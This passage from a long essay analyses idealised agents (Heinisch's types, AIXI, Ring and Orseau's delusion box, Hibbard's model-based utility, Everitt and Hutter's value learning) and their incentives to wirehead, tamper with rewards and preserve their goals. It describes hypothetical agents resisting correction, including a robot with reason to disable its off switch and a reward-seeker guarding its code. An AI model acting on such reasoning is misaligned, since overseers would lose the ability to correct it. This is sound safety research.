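Heinisch considered the same problem in her post on idealised agents. She imagined a screen that displays the agent's current goals and may show different ones later. Her Agent 1 is an ignorant agent, since it pursues the goals now on the screen as if they would stay there. Agent 2 tries to maximise the utility that the screen will show at each moment, so it is close to the hedonistic agent. Agent 3, which can be called a hindsight agent, scores everything by the goals on the screen at the very end. Agent 4, which a commenter proposed, is the realistic agent, because it evaluates the future by its present goals while knowing that other goals will guide its later choices.

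Another commenter suggested a simple game to tell such agents apart. The agent sends A or B, then sends A or B again. Between the two moves, a program changes the payoffs stored in the agent's memory, and the agent knows this in advance.

| Moves | Original payoff | Payoff after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

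The realistic agent works backwards. If it sends A first, its later self will prefer B, because the new payoffs are 10 for B and −1 for A. That result is worth −1 by the original payoffs. If it sends B first, its later self will again choose B, for 1 instead of 0, and that result is also worth 1 by the original payoffs. So it sends B. It can't get the 10, because its later self won't cooperate.

The ignorant agent sends A, hoping to get 10 by sending A again. It then sends B instead and gets the worst result by its original payoffs. Heinisch calls such an agent dynamically inconsistent because it plans for opportunities that it predictably won't take. The hindsight agent makes the same two moves on purpose because they are worth 10 by the final payoffs. The hedonistic agent also makes these moves if the whole payoff arrives after the second one.

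Suppose the agent can give up points to stop the program from running. The realistic agent would get 10 points without the change and 1 with it, so it should give up as many as 9 to prevent the change. The ignorant agent expects 10 either way and the hindsight agent can get 10 either way, so neither should give up any. An agent can therefore be willing to give up a lot to defend its goals even though nobody programmed it to value having them.

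The commenter who proposed Agent 4 described it as a set of agents, one for each utility function it might have, playing a game with one another. People similarly treat their later selves as separate agents when they put biscuits on a high shelf to avoid eating them later.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring devised a harsher test, the Simpleton Gambit. It offers an agent maximal utility forever if it lets itself be turned into a simpleton that always takes the same default action. In Heinisch's version, accepting the offer replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every future the highest possible score.

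The hindsight agent always accepts. The hedonistic agent compares what it would lose now with what it would gain from perfect scores later. Suppose it would lose 0.6 in the current step by accepting, and would average 0.6 in each later step if it refused. As a simpleton it would score 1 in each later step, a gain of 0.4. It refuses if there is only one later step, because the gain is smaller than the loss, and accepts if there are two, because it gains 0.8. The ignorant agent's choice depends on whether its utility function refers to the part of memory that stores its goals, because otherwise it can't tell the two futures apart.

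The realistic agent refuses if the default action would serve its present goals less well than its own actions could. It would accept in other cases. For example, if someone guaranteed the orchid's survival on condition that the botanist never act again, she would get at least 10 points by accepting, assuming she didn't suffer, compared with 6 for carrying on.

This helps explain why LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Simpleton Gambit* can hold that a utility-maximising agent would accept an offer of an extremely high reward, greater than it could get in any other way. If the agent's present utility function measures reward, accepting is the best choice by its present goals, and it doesn't need to adopt new ones. The entry also warns that an agent that accepts by mistake, when no such reward is coming, will be unable to do anything about it.

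Heinisch also considers a case in which the agent will become a simpleton after the current step, whatever it does. The hindsight agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, because its final utility function will rate all futures equally. The ignorant agent carries on as usual. The hedonistic agent cares only about the step it has left. A realistic agent would use that step to prepare for its own uselessness, as the botanist might by moving the orchid to a spot where it needs no tending.

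Heinisch rejected the ignorant agent because it was inconsistent and the hindsight agent because it would readily wirehead, which left the hedonistic agent. She compared it to people who choose bliss over the power to achieve things, especially when they have little chance of achieving much. A commenter pointed out that it would also steer towards easily satisfied goals whenever it could, and she agreed that it would probably accept the gambit. After the two of them worked out how to write down Agent 4, she said she liked it. Agent 4 is clearly the better model for an agent that wants something to be true of the world, since the others will give up that goal for an easier one or lose it through carelessness.

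### What it costs to keep one's goals

The realistic agent protects its original utility function whether or not its designers got that function right. Suppose they told a gardening robot to maximise the number of orchids on a hillside, and then found it pulling up every other plant. The hillside will have 1,000 orchids if they leave the robot alone, but 400 orchids and a healthy meadow if they correct it. By the robot's present goals, the correction is a loss of 600 orchids, so it has a reason to hide from them, argue with them or disable its off switch. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which AI researchers discuss under the name "corrigibility", an agent's willingness to accept correction.

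Agents that care only about reward can also be protective of their code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) consider one that can set its own reward signal to the maximum, in an environment that might replace its code with a simpleton's. Once it has set the signal, only losing its code can lower its utility. In the simple case they analyse, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive.

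Some ways of teaching an agent values have the same problem. If its designers plan to replace its utility function gradually as it learns what people want, then early on it has a reason to stop the learning and keep its current function. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes this as a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which motivates an agent to manipulate the process, and he presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. In the earlier payoff game, if the agent received 9 extra points whenever the program ran, it would get 10 with or without the change and have no reason to block it.

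A realistic agent may also stop exploring. Designers often make learning systems try actions that look inferior, sometimes at random, so that they can correct false beliefs about the world. These experiments usually lower the agent's expected utility by its own estimates, so it may remove the part of itself that carries them out.

None of this gives the agent a reason to avoid useful facts, because learning threatens its goals only if it replaces them. The botanist wants to know which soil suits the orchid so that she can save it. An agent that is unsure what its fixed utility function requires can also learn more about that function without acquiring a new one.

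### Growing up

People change their goals all the time, often for the better. Forrester thinks that judging such changes by a person's present desires would condemn nearly all of them. People tend to bring about what they want, so when someone stops wanting a thing, it becomes less likely to happen, which is a worse outcome by her present desires. By this standard, a five-year-old who wants to be an astronaut should never let herself outgrow that wish.

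This objection goes a little too far. Suppose that becoming an astronaut is worth 10 points to the child and that keeping the ambition would give her a one in a thousand chance of becoming one. Losing the ambition then lowers her expected score by only a hundredth of a point. If she also wants to enjoy her adult life, and an interest in woodworking would make that life even slightly more pleasant, replacing the ambition with that interest would better serve her present desires. But the objection succeeds when the present desire is strong and achievable. A young man who now wants only to sail round the world may be right that having children would prevent it, even though he might come to love them far more than he ever loved sailing.

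If we score his change of heart by his later desires, it comes out well, but this method also brings back the problem of the surgeon. When a person could acquire either of two desires, each scores better by its own standard, so the natural tie-breaker is to form the one she can more easily satisfy. It is then better for her to want to do woodworking than to want to go to Mars. By the same reasoning, the best desires to have are the ones the desire machine supplies, which are for things that are already so.

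Coherence seems a poor test of whether a change of desire is reasonable. Requiring the change to make a person's desires fit together better would rule out the surgery as too abrupt to be a coherent extension of what she wants now. But Forrester replies that an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of a five-year-old's either, and nobody thinks growing up was a mistake. Coherence is also too easy to achieve. Someone with no desires has a perfectly coherent set, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his others. And if satisfied desires are what make a life go well, the person in the desire machine would be better off even if she was wrong to enter it.

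Forrester's own solution is that desires, like fears, can be fitting or unfitting. It is fitting to fear something that could hurt you and to want something that is worth wanting. The more fitting a desire is, the more satisfying it adds to a person's well-being, so a woman who has come to want every injustice in the world gains little from getting her wish. What is worth wanting can vary between individuals, since dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner, but it doesn't depend only on what they happen to want.

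That may be the right account of well-being, but a utility function doesn't by itself supply a standard for what is worth wanting, so the agent must already care about meeting one. The botanist might care about this. She could approve in advance of a year of study that would convince her a rare moss mattered more than her orchid, yet refuse surgery that had the same result. Her utility function would then have to depend on how she came by her desires as well as on what happens to the plants, which the axioms allow. A five-year-old probably has no such wish to improve her own desires, so this better explains how an adult can welcome growth than why a child should.

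## Agents whose utility depends on what they observe or believe

An agent that wanted only to see orchids, or only to believe that they exist, would lack the botanist's reason for refusing the experience machine. Computer scientists have worked out what agents that care only about what they observe would do if they could control their own inputs, and economists have modelled people who care about what they believe.

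### AIXI

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that seeks reward in an environment it initially knows nothing about. In each cycle, AIXI acts, and the environment returns an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to maximise its total reward over its lifetime. Hutter expected people to supply the rewards, because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". Although the rewards would represent people's judgement of AIXI's work, AIXI values only the rewards themselves.

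AIXI has to guess what kind of environment it is in. It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs and drops any program that contradicts what it has observed so far. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A plan is then worth

V(plan) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

where q runs over the surviving programs, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards that q would hand out from now until the end of AIXI's life if AIXI followed the plan.

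Suppose two programs still fit AIXI's observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter has four times the weight. Pressing the left button earns 1 if the shorter program is correct, and pressing the right button earns 3 if the longer one is correct. Otherwise, the press earns nothing. Left scores 4 × 1 = 4 and right scores 1 × 3 = 3, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, it rules out the shorter program and presses right from then on.

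AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but researchers have built approximations. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a formal measure of machine intelligence as the expected reward an agent would collect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. No agent can score higher than AIXI on this measure, so if AIXI would tamper with its own reward, we can't attribute that to a lack of intelligence.

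The future-estimate rule can't explain this either. AIXI scores its plans by what it believes now, as the botanist does, but it values different things.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked what agents like AIXI would do if they could alter their own inputs. They divided the environment into an inner environment, where everything of interest happens, and a delusion box, which stands between the inner environment and the agent. At each step the agent's action has two parts. One part goes to the inner environment as an ordinary action, and the other is a program, d, for the box to run. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies the program to it, and the agent receives

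o = d(oᵉ)

At first d changes nothing. Later the agent might write a program that turns a picture of a dying orchid into a picture of a healthy one, or a reward of 0.2 into a reward of 1. The box stands for any such shortcut, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers the reward. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment can't read the program, so nothing in that environment can punish the agent for using it.

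The term "delusion" is slightly misleading because these agents remember everything they have done, including what they told the box to do. An agent that sets its reward to 1 knows that the 1 comes from its own instructions to the box, whereas Nozick's user forgets that she is in a tank.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

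| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| reward-seeking | the reward in each observation | sets the reward to 1 |
| goal-seeking | observing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | shows itself the goal |
| prediction-seeking | predicting each observation correctly | produces something easy to predict |
| knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date | mostly leaves it alone |

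The goal-seeker's utility function takes only observations as input, though the agent might look like the botanist. Its goal is to receive a sequence of observations that counts as success, and the box can supply one. Suppose a robot's goal is to see a repaired bridge. Each step of delay halves the goal's value, repairing the bridge takes 10 steps, and faking the observations takes 2. Faking is worth at least P × 2⁻², where P is the robot's probability that it has a box, and repairing the bridge is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The robot will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 2⁻⁸, about 0.4 percent.

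The prediction-seeker learns that it has a box long before it understands the rest of the world. In Ring and Orseau's setting, every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining possibilities, by weight, so an agent needs about n mistakes to identify an environment with a prior probability of 2⁻ⁿ. If the true environment has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent needs about 1,000 mistakes to identify it. But if all the environments that contain a box have a combined prior of 2⁻²⁰, the agent needs only about 20 mistakes to learn that it has one. It can then use the box to feed itself an endless row of zeros, which it can predict without error.

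### How long the reward-seeker holds out

Ring and Orseau work out the latest point at which the reward-seeker starts using the box. Let P be the probability the reward-seeker assigns to a box existing, and let r be the average reward it would get without using one. Rewards run from 0 to 1.

If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists. At worst it gets 0 when there is no box, so trying is worth at least P. If it doesn't try, it gets r when the box exists. At best it gets 1 when there is no box, so not trying is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). Trying is certainly better once

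P > P × r + 1 − P

which rearranges to P × (2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, when the average honest reward is 0.5, and 1/1.1, or about 0.91, when the average is 0.9. An agent that already does well has less to gain from cheating, so it may wait to cheat until it is more confident that the box is there.

These figures give the latest point at which the agent would act, and it may well act sooner. The derivation assumes that a failed attempt leaves the agent with no reward and that a world without a box would give the maximum reward. Suppose instead that the agent has 100 steps left, gets a reward of 0.5 per step for honest work whether or not there is a box, and can find out whether there is one by giving up one step's reward. Trying is worth P × 100 + (1 − P) × 49.5, compared with 50 for carrying on, so the agent should try as soon as P exceeds about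 1 percent.

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" and give full proofs only where they can. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to think a box probably exists, but an agent that settles early into a routine might never explore that much. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites them for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking", which slightly overstates their argument. Still, it is hard to see what would stop a reward-seeker from using the box once it believed the box existed, because nothing in its utility function counts against doing so.

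### Why curiosity resists the box, and what distracts it

The knowledge-seeker starts with a large set of possible environments and tries to rule out as many as possible. Suppose there are 16 equally likely environments, and 8 of them contain a box. If the agent uses the box to feed itself made-up data, all 8 would produce the same data however else they differ, so it can't rule out any of them and the remaining probability never falls below 8/16. If it observes the inner environment instead, it may eventually rule out all but the true one and get down to 1/16.

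The argument shows only that the agent won't use the box consistently. Occasional use might be informative, for example to check that the box exists. The argument also concerns an optimal version of the agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment but still scores itself by how much its observations would rule out. Ring and Orseau expect the ordinary learning version to behave similarly.

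A knowledge-seeking agent has a different weakness. One version tries to maximise the entropy of its inputs, roughly their unpredictability, and nothing is less predictable than random noise. Observing ten coin tosses rules out 1,023 of the 1,024 programs that differ only in their predictions of those tosses, but it teaches the agent nothing useful. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents in small grid worlds, placed a source of random inputs next to the starting square. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and kept watching the noise.

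A third agent in the demonstration explored normally. It sought information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. Once it knew that the square was random, more noise didn't change those beliefs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) adds that an agent of this kind also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. However, calculating information gain takes a lot of computation. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), methods based on it have to track probabilities over whole environments and are hard to scale up to visual tasks such as Atari games or robotics.

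Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, since it alone behaves as its designers intended. I think this overrates it. The agent avoids the box because the box is uninformative, and it has no preference about how the world turns out. It would study the botanist's orchid, and would cut it up if it could learn more that way.

### Guarding the box

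Hutter had already considered whether AIXI would tamper with its reward. In 2003 he thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who rewarded it, but that AIXI would probably not hack the reward signal directly, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive. He compared this to most people's refusal to take hard drugs. In 2012 he still answered "likely no", reasoning that an early death would mean little reward in the long run, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau.

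The agents described so far can't die, so they have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau therefore built a second model, in which the agent's code is stored in the inner environment. The environment can read and overwrite the code, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there. This agent is related to AIXI but not identical to it. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* makes the same point about AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which is no longer AIXItl if someone connects its output to its own source code.

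In the simplest case, the only danger is that the environment will turn the agent into a simpleton whose box outputs 0. A reward-seeker that has set its reward to 1 then has a utility of 1 at each step while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise, and so does an agent that aims only to survive. Because both look equally far ahead, the same policy is best for both.

The reward-seeker therefore still has reason to protect its code after it has set the box. Suppose it cares about the next 100 steps and has a 1 percent chance of losing its code at each step. Its expected total reward is about 63. If it can cut the risk to 0.1 percent, the total rises to about 95. Honest work at 0.5 a step would bring only 50, even with no risk. Almost all the agent can still gain comes from making itself safer. In a more realistic model, where somebody could also remove the box, it would have to guard the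 box as well as its code.

Hutter's comparison with hard drugs is weak here because drugs damage the user's judgement, whereas the reward-seeker can replace the reward and leave the rest of its observation alone. It still sees the world and can plan against threats. It can even track the true reward if that information also appears elsewhere in the observation.

The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can't so easily use the box and still watch for danger, because they have to replace the observations themselves, which leaves them blind. The goal-seeker might first find safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might pursue its goal without the box, if that is not too dangerous. The prediction-seeker has to choose between watching for danger, which means making mistakes, and predicting perfectly without seeing what is coming. The knowledge-seeker must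 also stay intact to learn, but survival isn't enough, because an agent that sits safely in a corner learns nothing.

Caring only about survival can also trap an agent in a false belief. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once a survival agent thinks this is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

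The survival result depends on how the rewards compare with what follows the loss of the code. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied a similar question for AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The probabilities that AIXI uses can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as its estimate of the chance that it will die. Death counts as 0 because it brings no further reward. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, living is never worse than dying. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, they lie between −1 and 0, and the same agent does best by dying as soon as possible. Subtracting a constant from a utility function normally doesn't change what an agent prefers, but here it lowers every reward and leaves the value of death at 0. Ring and Orseau's agent defends its code because the simpleton gets 0, and it would have no reason to do so if the simpleton's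 box went on producing 1.

### The price of a pleasant belief

An agent that has set its own reward may still have entirely accurate beliefs. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) instead models people whose evidence is genuine but whose beliefs are too optimistic. In the model, people enjoy looking forward to good things, so someone who expects to be rich next year is happier today, whether or not she will be rich. But she also acts on her expectations, and if they are too high she will make worse decisions.

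In the two-period version of the model, a person makes an investment in the first period and spends the proceeds in the second. Her well-being is the average of how happy she is in each. Leaving out a discount factor that multiplies both terms, this is

W = ½ Ê[u] + ½ E[u]

Here Ê[u] is the utility she expects given her own beliefs, and E[u] is the utility she will get on average given the true probabilities. The best beliefs for her are those that maximize W, assuming she invests in line with them.

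For example, a woman has £100 and can stake any share of it on a venture that will either double the stake or lose it. The true chance of success is 60 percent. Her utility is 100 ln(W/£100), where W is her final wealth, so ending up with £100 is worth 0. If she thinks the chance of success is q, the best share to stake is 2q − 1.

| Her estimate of success | Share she stakes | Utility she expects | True average utility | W |
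|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 40% | 8.2 | −0.2 | 4.0 |
| 82% | 64% | 22.2 | −11.2 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 90% | 49.5 | −53.6 | −2.1 |

Her well-being is highest when she believes that the chance is about 82 percent. A little optimism is nearly always worthwhile in this model, because her stake was already the best one and a slight change to it hardly affects her real prospects. If her estimate rises from 60 to 61 percent, her anticipation gains 0.43 points and her real prospects lose only 0.02. Larger errors do far more damage to her prospects, and by 95 percent the loss outweighs the pleasure of anticipation.

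Brunnermeier and Parker use the model to explain why people buy lottery tickets and save too little. It also predicts that people will be more realistic when mistakes would do more harm. Someone whose future income is only slightly uncertain may turn down fair insurance because she expects to do well without it. If the risk is large, the beliefs that serve her best are pessimistic enough that she buys the insurance.

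If the real outcome didn't count at all, she would do best to be certain of success, and she would stake everything. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes a similar case, in which an agent can reach a target by costly effort, luck or both. An unconstrained optimist believes that luck alone will be enough, makes no effort and expects a perfect result. This resembles what the delusion box does for the goal-seeker, except that the optimist is sincerely mistaken. Brunnermeier and Parker also limit optimism by assuming that nobody can believe in something impossible. A woman can overrate her lottery ticket, but she can't expect to win without one. The experience machine removes this limit too, since it makes the botanist confident about an orchid that is certain to die.

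In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people don't choose their beliefs, which come from a hard-wired, unconscious process. Given those beliefs, they are orthodox agents whose probabilities add up to 1, who update on new evidence by Bayes' rule, and who choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Brunnermeier and Parker also think that such people would be hard to exploit again and again, because repeated large losses would outweigh the benefits of optimism.

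Now suppose the woman knows the true chance and has W as her own utility function. Somebody offers her a pill that will raise her estimate to 82 percent and make her forget having taken it. She should be willing to give up as much as 3.5 points for it, the difference between 5.5 and 2.0. She works out the pill's effects, including its effect on her money, from what she knows now, so she isn't using the future-estimate rule. She gives some weight to what she will believe as well as to what will happen.

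Preferences like these cause trouble if we leave beliefs out of the description of the outcomes. Brunnermeier and Parker note that Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, and separately Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler, found difficulties for expected utility theory when people with anticipatory feelings decide whether to acquire information. If only money and health count, free information can't lower a person's expected utility, so someone who refuses a free medical test seems irrational. If her peace of mind in the meantime also counts, her refusal may make sense. Similarly, a child may be better off not knowing what her birthday presents are until the day. Jeffrey's theory can represent these preferences because "I expect to be well" and "I will be well" are both propositions.

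### Different aims with the same facts

Suppose the botanist and a reward-seeking robot look after the orchid together, and people give the robot a reward of 0.4 per step for its help. Each can enter a machine that will show a hillside full of orchids, and the robot's machine will also set its reward to 1 per step. They agree that the hillside will not be real and that the orchid will die if they go in. The botanist refuses because they value staying at 6 and entering at 3, while the robot accepts because entering gives it more reward per step.

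Neither the botanist nor the robot has made a mistake that the other could point out. The robot already knows that the orchids in the machine aren't real, and the botanist already knows that she would never notice the difference. The robot would be irrational if it paid to swap one machine for another that gave less reward, just as the botanist would be if she entered the machine against her own ranking.

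The people who built the robot to save orchids have good reason to be disappointed. But from the robot's own point of view, "it is just doing its job", as Ring and Orseau say of an agent that reprograms its reward. Making the robot a better reasoner wouldn't solve the problem, and might only lead it to find the machine sooner. Its designers would have to give it a different aim, for instance by defining its utility on its model of the world, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes.

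## Agents whose utility depends on a model of the world

A robot that values the sight of orchids will accept a machine that shows it images of orchids. If its designers want it to value living orchids, they have to define its utility over something beyond what its camera records, even though the camera is its only source of information about the orchids. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) takes the usual shortcut of defining utility over sequences of perceptions, and acknowledges that this is philosophically questionable. It compares the shortcut to assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends but not about the people themselves.

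In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes an agent that uses its history to build a world model, an internal representation of the world and how it responds to actions, and then calculates its utility from that model. The idea came from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged that they were reasonably happy. Watching a film that evening would change his beliefs about a make-believe world but not about the dogs.

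### Two steps from history to utility

Let h be the agent's history, which is everything it has done and observed so far. In the first step, the agent looks for the program q that best explains h. It chooses the one with the highest

P(h | q) × ρ(q)

where P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. The programs can involve chance. If q produces a 1 with a probability of 0.8 and a 0 otherwise, the observations 1, 0, 1 have a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that always produces 1 gives them a probability of 0, so the agent rejects it, however short it is.

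A program also has internal variables that the agent may never observe, such as whether an orchid behind a rock is alive. Let z be a possible history of those variables. In the second step, the agent computes

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where u_q assigns a utility to each combination of h and z. If a living orchid is worth 10 and the model gives it an 80 percent chance of being alive, u(h) is 8.

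The history has to include the agent's actions. A picture of a healthy orchid is good evidence if the robot took it with an untouched camera, but no evidence if the robot told a delusion box to produce it. A utility function that took only observations as input would assign both pictures the same utility.

The robot scores a plan by the estimates it will make later. It will remember using the box and take that into account, so using the box won't bias those estimates. By the law of total expectation, they will agree on average with its present ones. This keeps the robot from making the botanist's mistake of entering the tank, although its rule resembles the future-estimate rule that would lead the botanist to do so. If the robot could also erase its memory, its designers would have to make it score plans by its present model instead.

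The designers also can't point to a variable in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", along with a description and photographs of John Smith. The agent spends a training period learning about its environment, then looks for something in its model that matches the specification. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps looking. The method therefore won't work in an environment the designers know nothing about, but Hibbard thinks they know enough about the physical world.

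### Why the agent looks after its sensors

One of Hibbard's two worked examples amounts to a game with a coin that the environment tosses again every four steps. At each step, the agent bets on what the coin will show next and scores 1 if it is right. An agent that watches the coin is always right on three of every four bets and right half the time on the fourth, so its average score is (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The agent could also use a delusion box to show itself whatever it likes. But its utility depends on the coin in its model, not on what it sees, so blocking its view of the coin would lower its average to 0.5, and it therefore doesn't use the box.

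In the other example, the agent must match a variable it never sees. Three on-off variables usually run through a fixed cycle of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of them and can work out the third. If it fed itself false observations, it could keep matching the third variable for a while by counting through the cycle, but errors would accumulate until it was only guessing.

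Hibbard explains both results by saying that the agent must keep observing because it needs more accurate estimates of the world to maximise its utility. That is true in betting games, where the agent scores points for being right. But an agent that wants an orchid to live benefits from more accurate estimates only if they improve its choices.

Suppose the robot thinks the soil is equally likely to be too wet or too dry, and it can either drain it or water it. The orchid has a 90 percent chance of surviving the right treatment and a 30 percent chance of surviving the wrong one. If the robot looks first, the chance of survival is 90 percent. If it acts without looking, the chance is (90 + 30)/2 = 60 percent. If a living orchid is worth 10 points, the robot should give up as many as 3 points to keep its camera working.

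Now suppose the robot's arm has broken, so it can do nothing more for the orchid, which has a 60 percent chance of surviving. The robot's later estimates will average 6 whether it looks or not. An agent with no decisions left has no reason to protect its sensors. The robot has no reason to fool its sensors either, since a false picture would leave its estimate at 6, but a trivial advantage such as saving battery power could now be reason enough to use the box. Hibbard mentions that observations also have no value to an agent that has perfectly learned a deterministic world, because it can predict everything without looking.

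Hibbard acknowledges that he has given examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. His argument also relies on the model being accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he says that someone whose model represents a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, and that inaccurate models will cause simpler failures than wireheading. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that even a model without serious errors is an approximation, because the agent has limited observations and computing power. The utility it calculates therefore only approximates what its designers intended.

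The designers also have to interpret the model correctly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses a version of Hibbard's idea in which a separate reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input. In its example, an agent on a grid gets a reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, and it can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward depends on the camera image, the agent gets the most reward by covering the lens with pictures of diamonds. If the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, the pictures don't increase its reward, because it knows it put them there.

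This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs accurately. A neural network may store a belief as a long list of numbers, and if the reward function misinterprets some of those lists, the agent can gain reward by entering the corresponding states. The paper also explains why an agent's need for information is a limited safeguard when the reward still depends on observations. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, covering the lens blinds the agent too, but if they have separate cameras, the agent can interfere with the reward function's camera and keep using its own.

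### Reward agents and utility agents

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, strip the problem down to a single choice. The agent takes an action a, which leads to a world state s. A principal, who may be a person or a program, looks at the state and issues a true reward. The agent's sensor may alter this on the way, and the agent receives the result, r. A reward agent takes the action with the highest

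V_RL(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r

while a utility agent takes the action with the highest

V_u(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s)

Here B stands for the agent's beliefs about what will happen. The received reward appears in the first formula but not in the second.

Suppose that winning a chess game is worth 1 and losing is worth −1, and that the best move has a 70 percent chance of winning. Both agents score the move at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The reward agent can raise its score to 1 by making its sensor report 1 whatever happens on the board. If the utility agent tampered with its sensor in the same way and played the same move, its score would still be 0.4.

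Everitt and Hutter compare this to the debate over Nozick's experience machine, and say that a reward agent would enter the machine and a utility agent would not. Their claim about utility agents is true only for some utility functions. The botanist would enter if the machine gave her enough pleasure, and a utility agent that valued only pleasure would enter even more readily.

Everitt and Hutter prove a more exact result. Divide the state s into the setting of the sensor, d, and everything else, x. In the chess example, x includes the pieces on the board, and d determines how the sensor turns true rewards into received ones. Suppose that utility doesn't depend on the sensor, so that u(x, d) = u(x). Then

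V_u(a) = Σₓ Σ_d B(x, d | a) × u(x)

= Σₓ u(x) × [Σ_d B(x, d | a)]

= Σₓ B(x | a) × u(x)

The second line takes u(x) outside the inner sum, since u(x) is the same for every d. The sum left in the brackets adds the probabilities of x occurring with each sensor setting d, which gives the probability of x, so d disappears from the calculation. Two actions with the same effects on the rest of the world therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor, and the agent has no incentive to delude itself.

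Small departures from independence do little harm. If tampering with the sensor can change utility by at most 0.01, the agent will give up at most 0.01 of utility elsewhere to do it.

The theorem removes a reason for the agent to tamper with its sensor, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the sensor accurate. Because the agent has only one action to take, it will never use anything it learns, like the robot with the broken arm. An agent with more choices ahead of it also has Hibbard's reason to keep its sensors working.

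### When a sensor is part of the world

It is tempting to conclude that any utility function over world states will prevent wireheading. Everitt and Hutter give a counterexample. Let u′(s) be the true reward for state s, and define a new utility function as

u_RL(s) = d(u′(s))

The function u_RL gives the reward that the sensor reports in state s. Because the sensor is part of the world, u_RL is a valid function of world states. It takes its highest value when the agent makes the sensor report 1 whatever happens, so a utility agent with this function will tamper with the sensor just as a reward agent would.

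A heating system whose utility depends on the position of a thermometer's needle could raise that utility by holding a match under the bulb while the house stays cold. The needle moves, so the system has brought about a real outcome, though not the one its owners wanted. Before we say that an agent values outcomes, we have to check that its utility depends on something besides its own sensors.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the botanist gives a utility of 10 to a living orchid that she sees with undeceived eyes, and 0 to everything else. Her utility depends on her senses, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. But her utility is 0 whenever her eyes are deceived, so deceiving herself can't raise it. The danger of self-deception comes from utility functions that rank some deluded state above the same state with accurate sensors.

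### Learning the utility function from rewards

Someone has to write a utility agent's utility function. That may be manageable for chess, but it is hard for a goal such as making people happy, and harder still if the agent represents the world in a neural network that its designers can't interpret. Rewards are much easier to provide, because the principal only has to judge the results. Value learning is an attempt to combine the two methods. The agent treats its observations as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function.

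In Everitt and Hutter's version, called value reinforcement learning, the evidence is the reward. The agent starts with a probability C(u) for each candidate utility function u. After receiving reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate that would have given s a different value. It scores an action by

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where C(u | s, r) is its updated probability for u.

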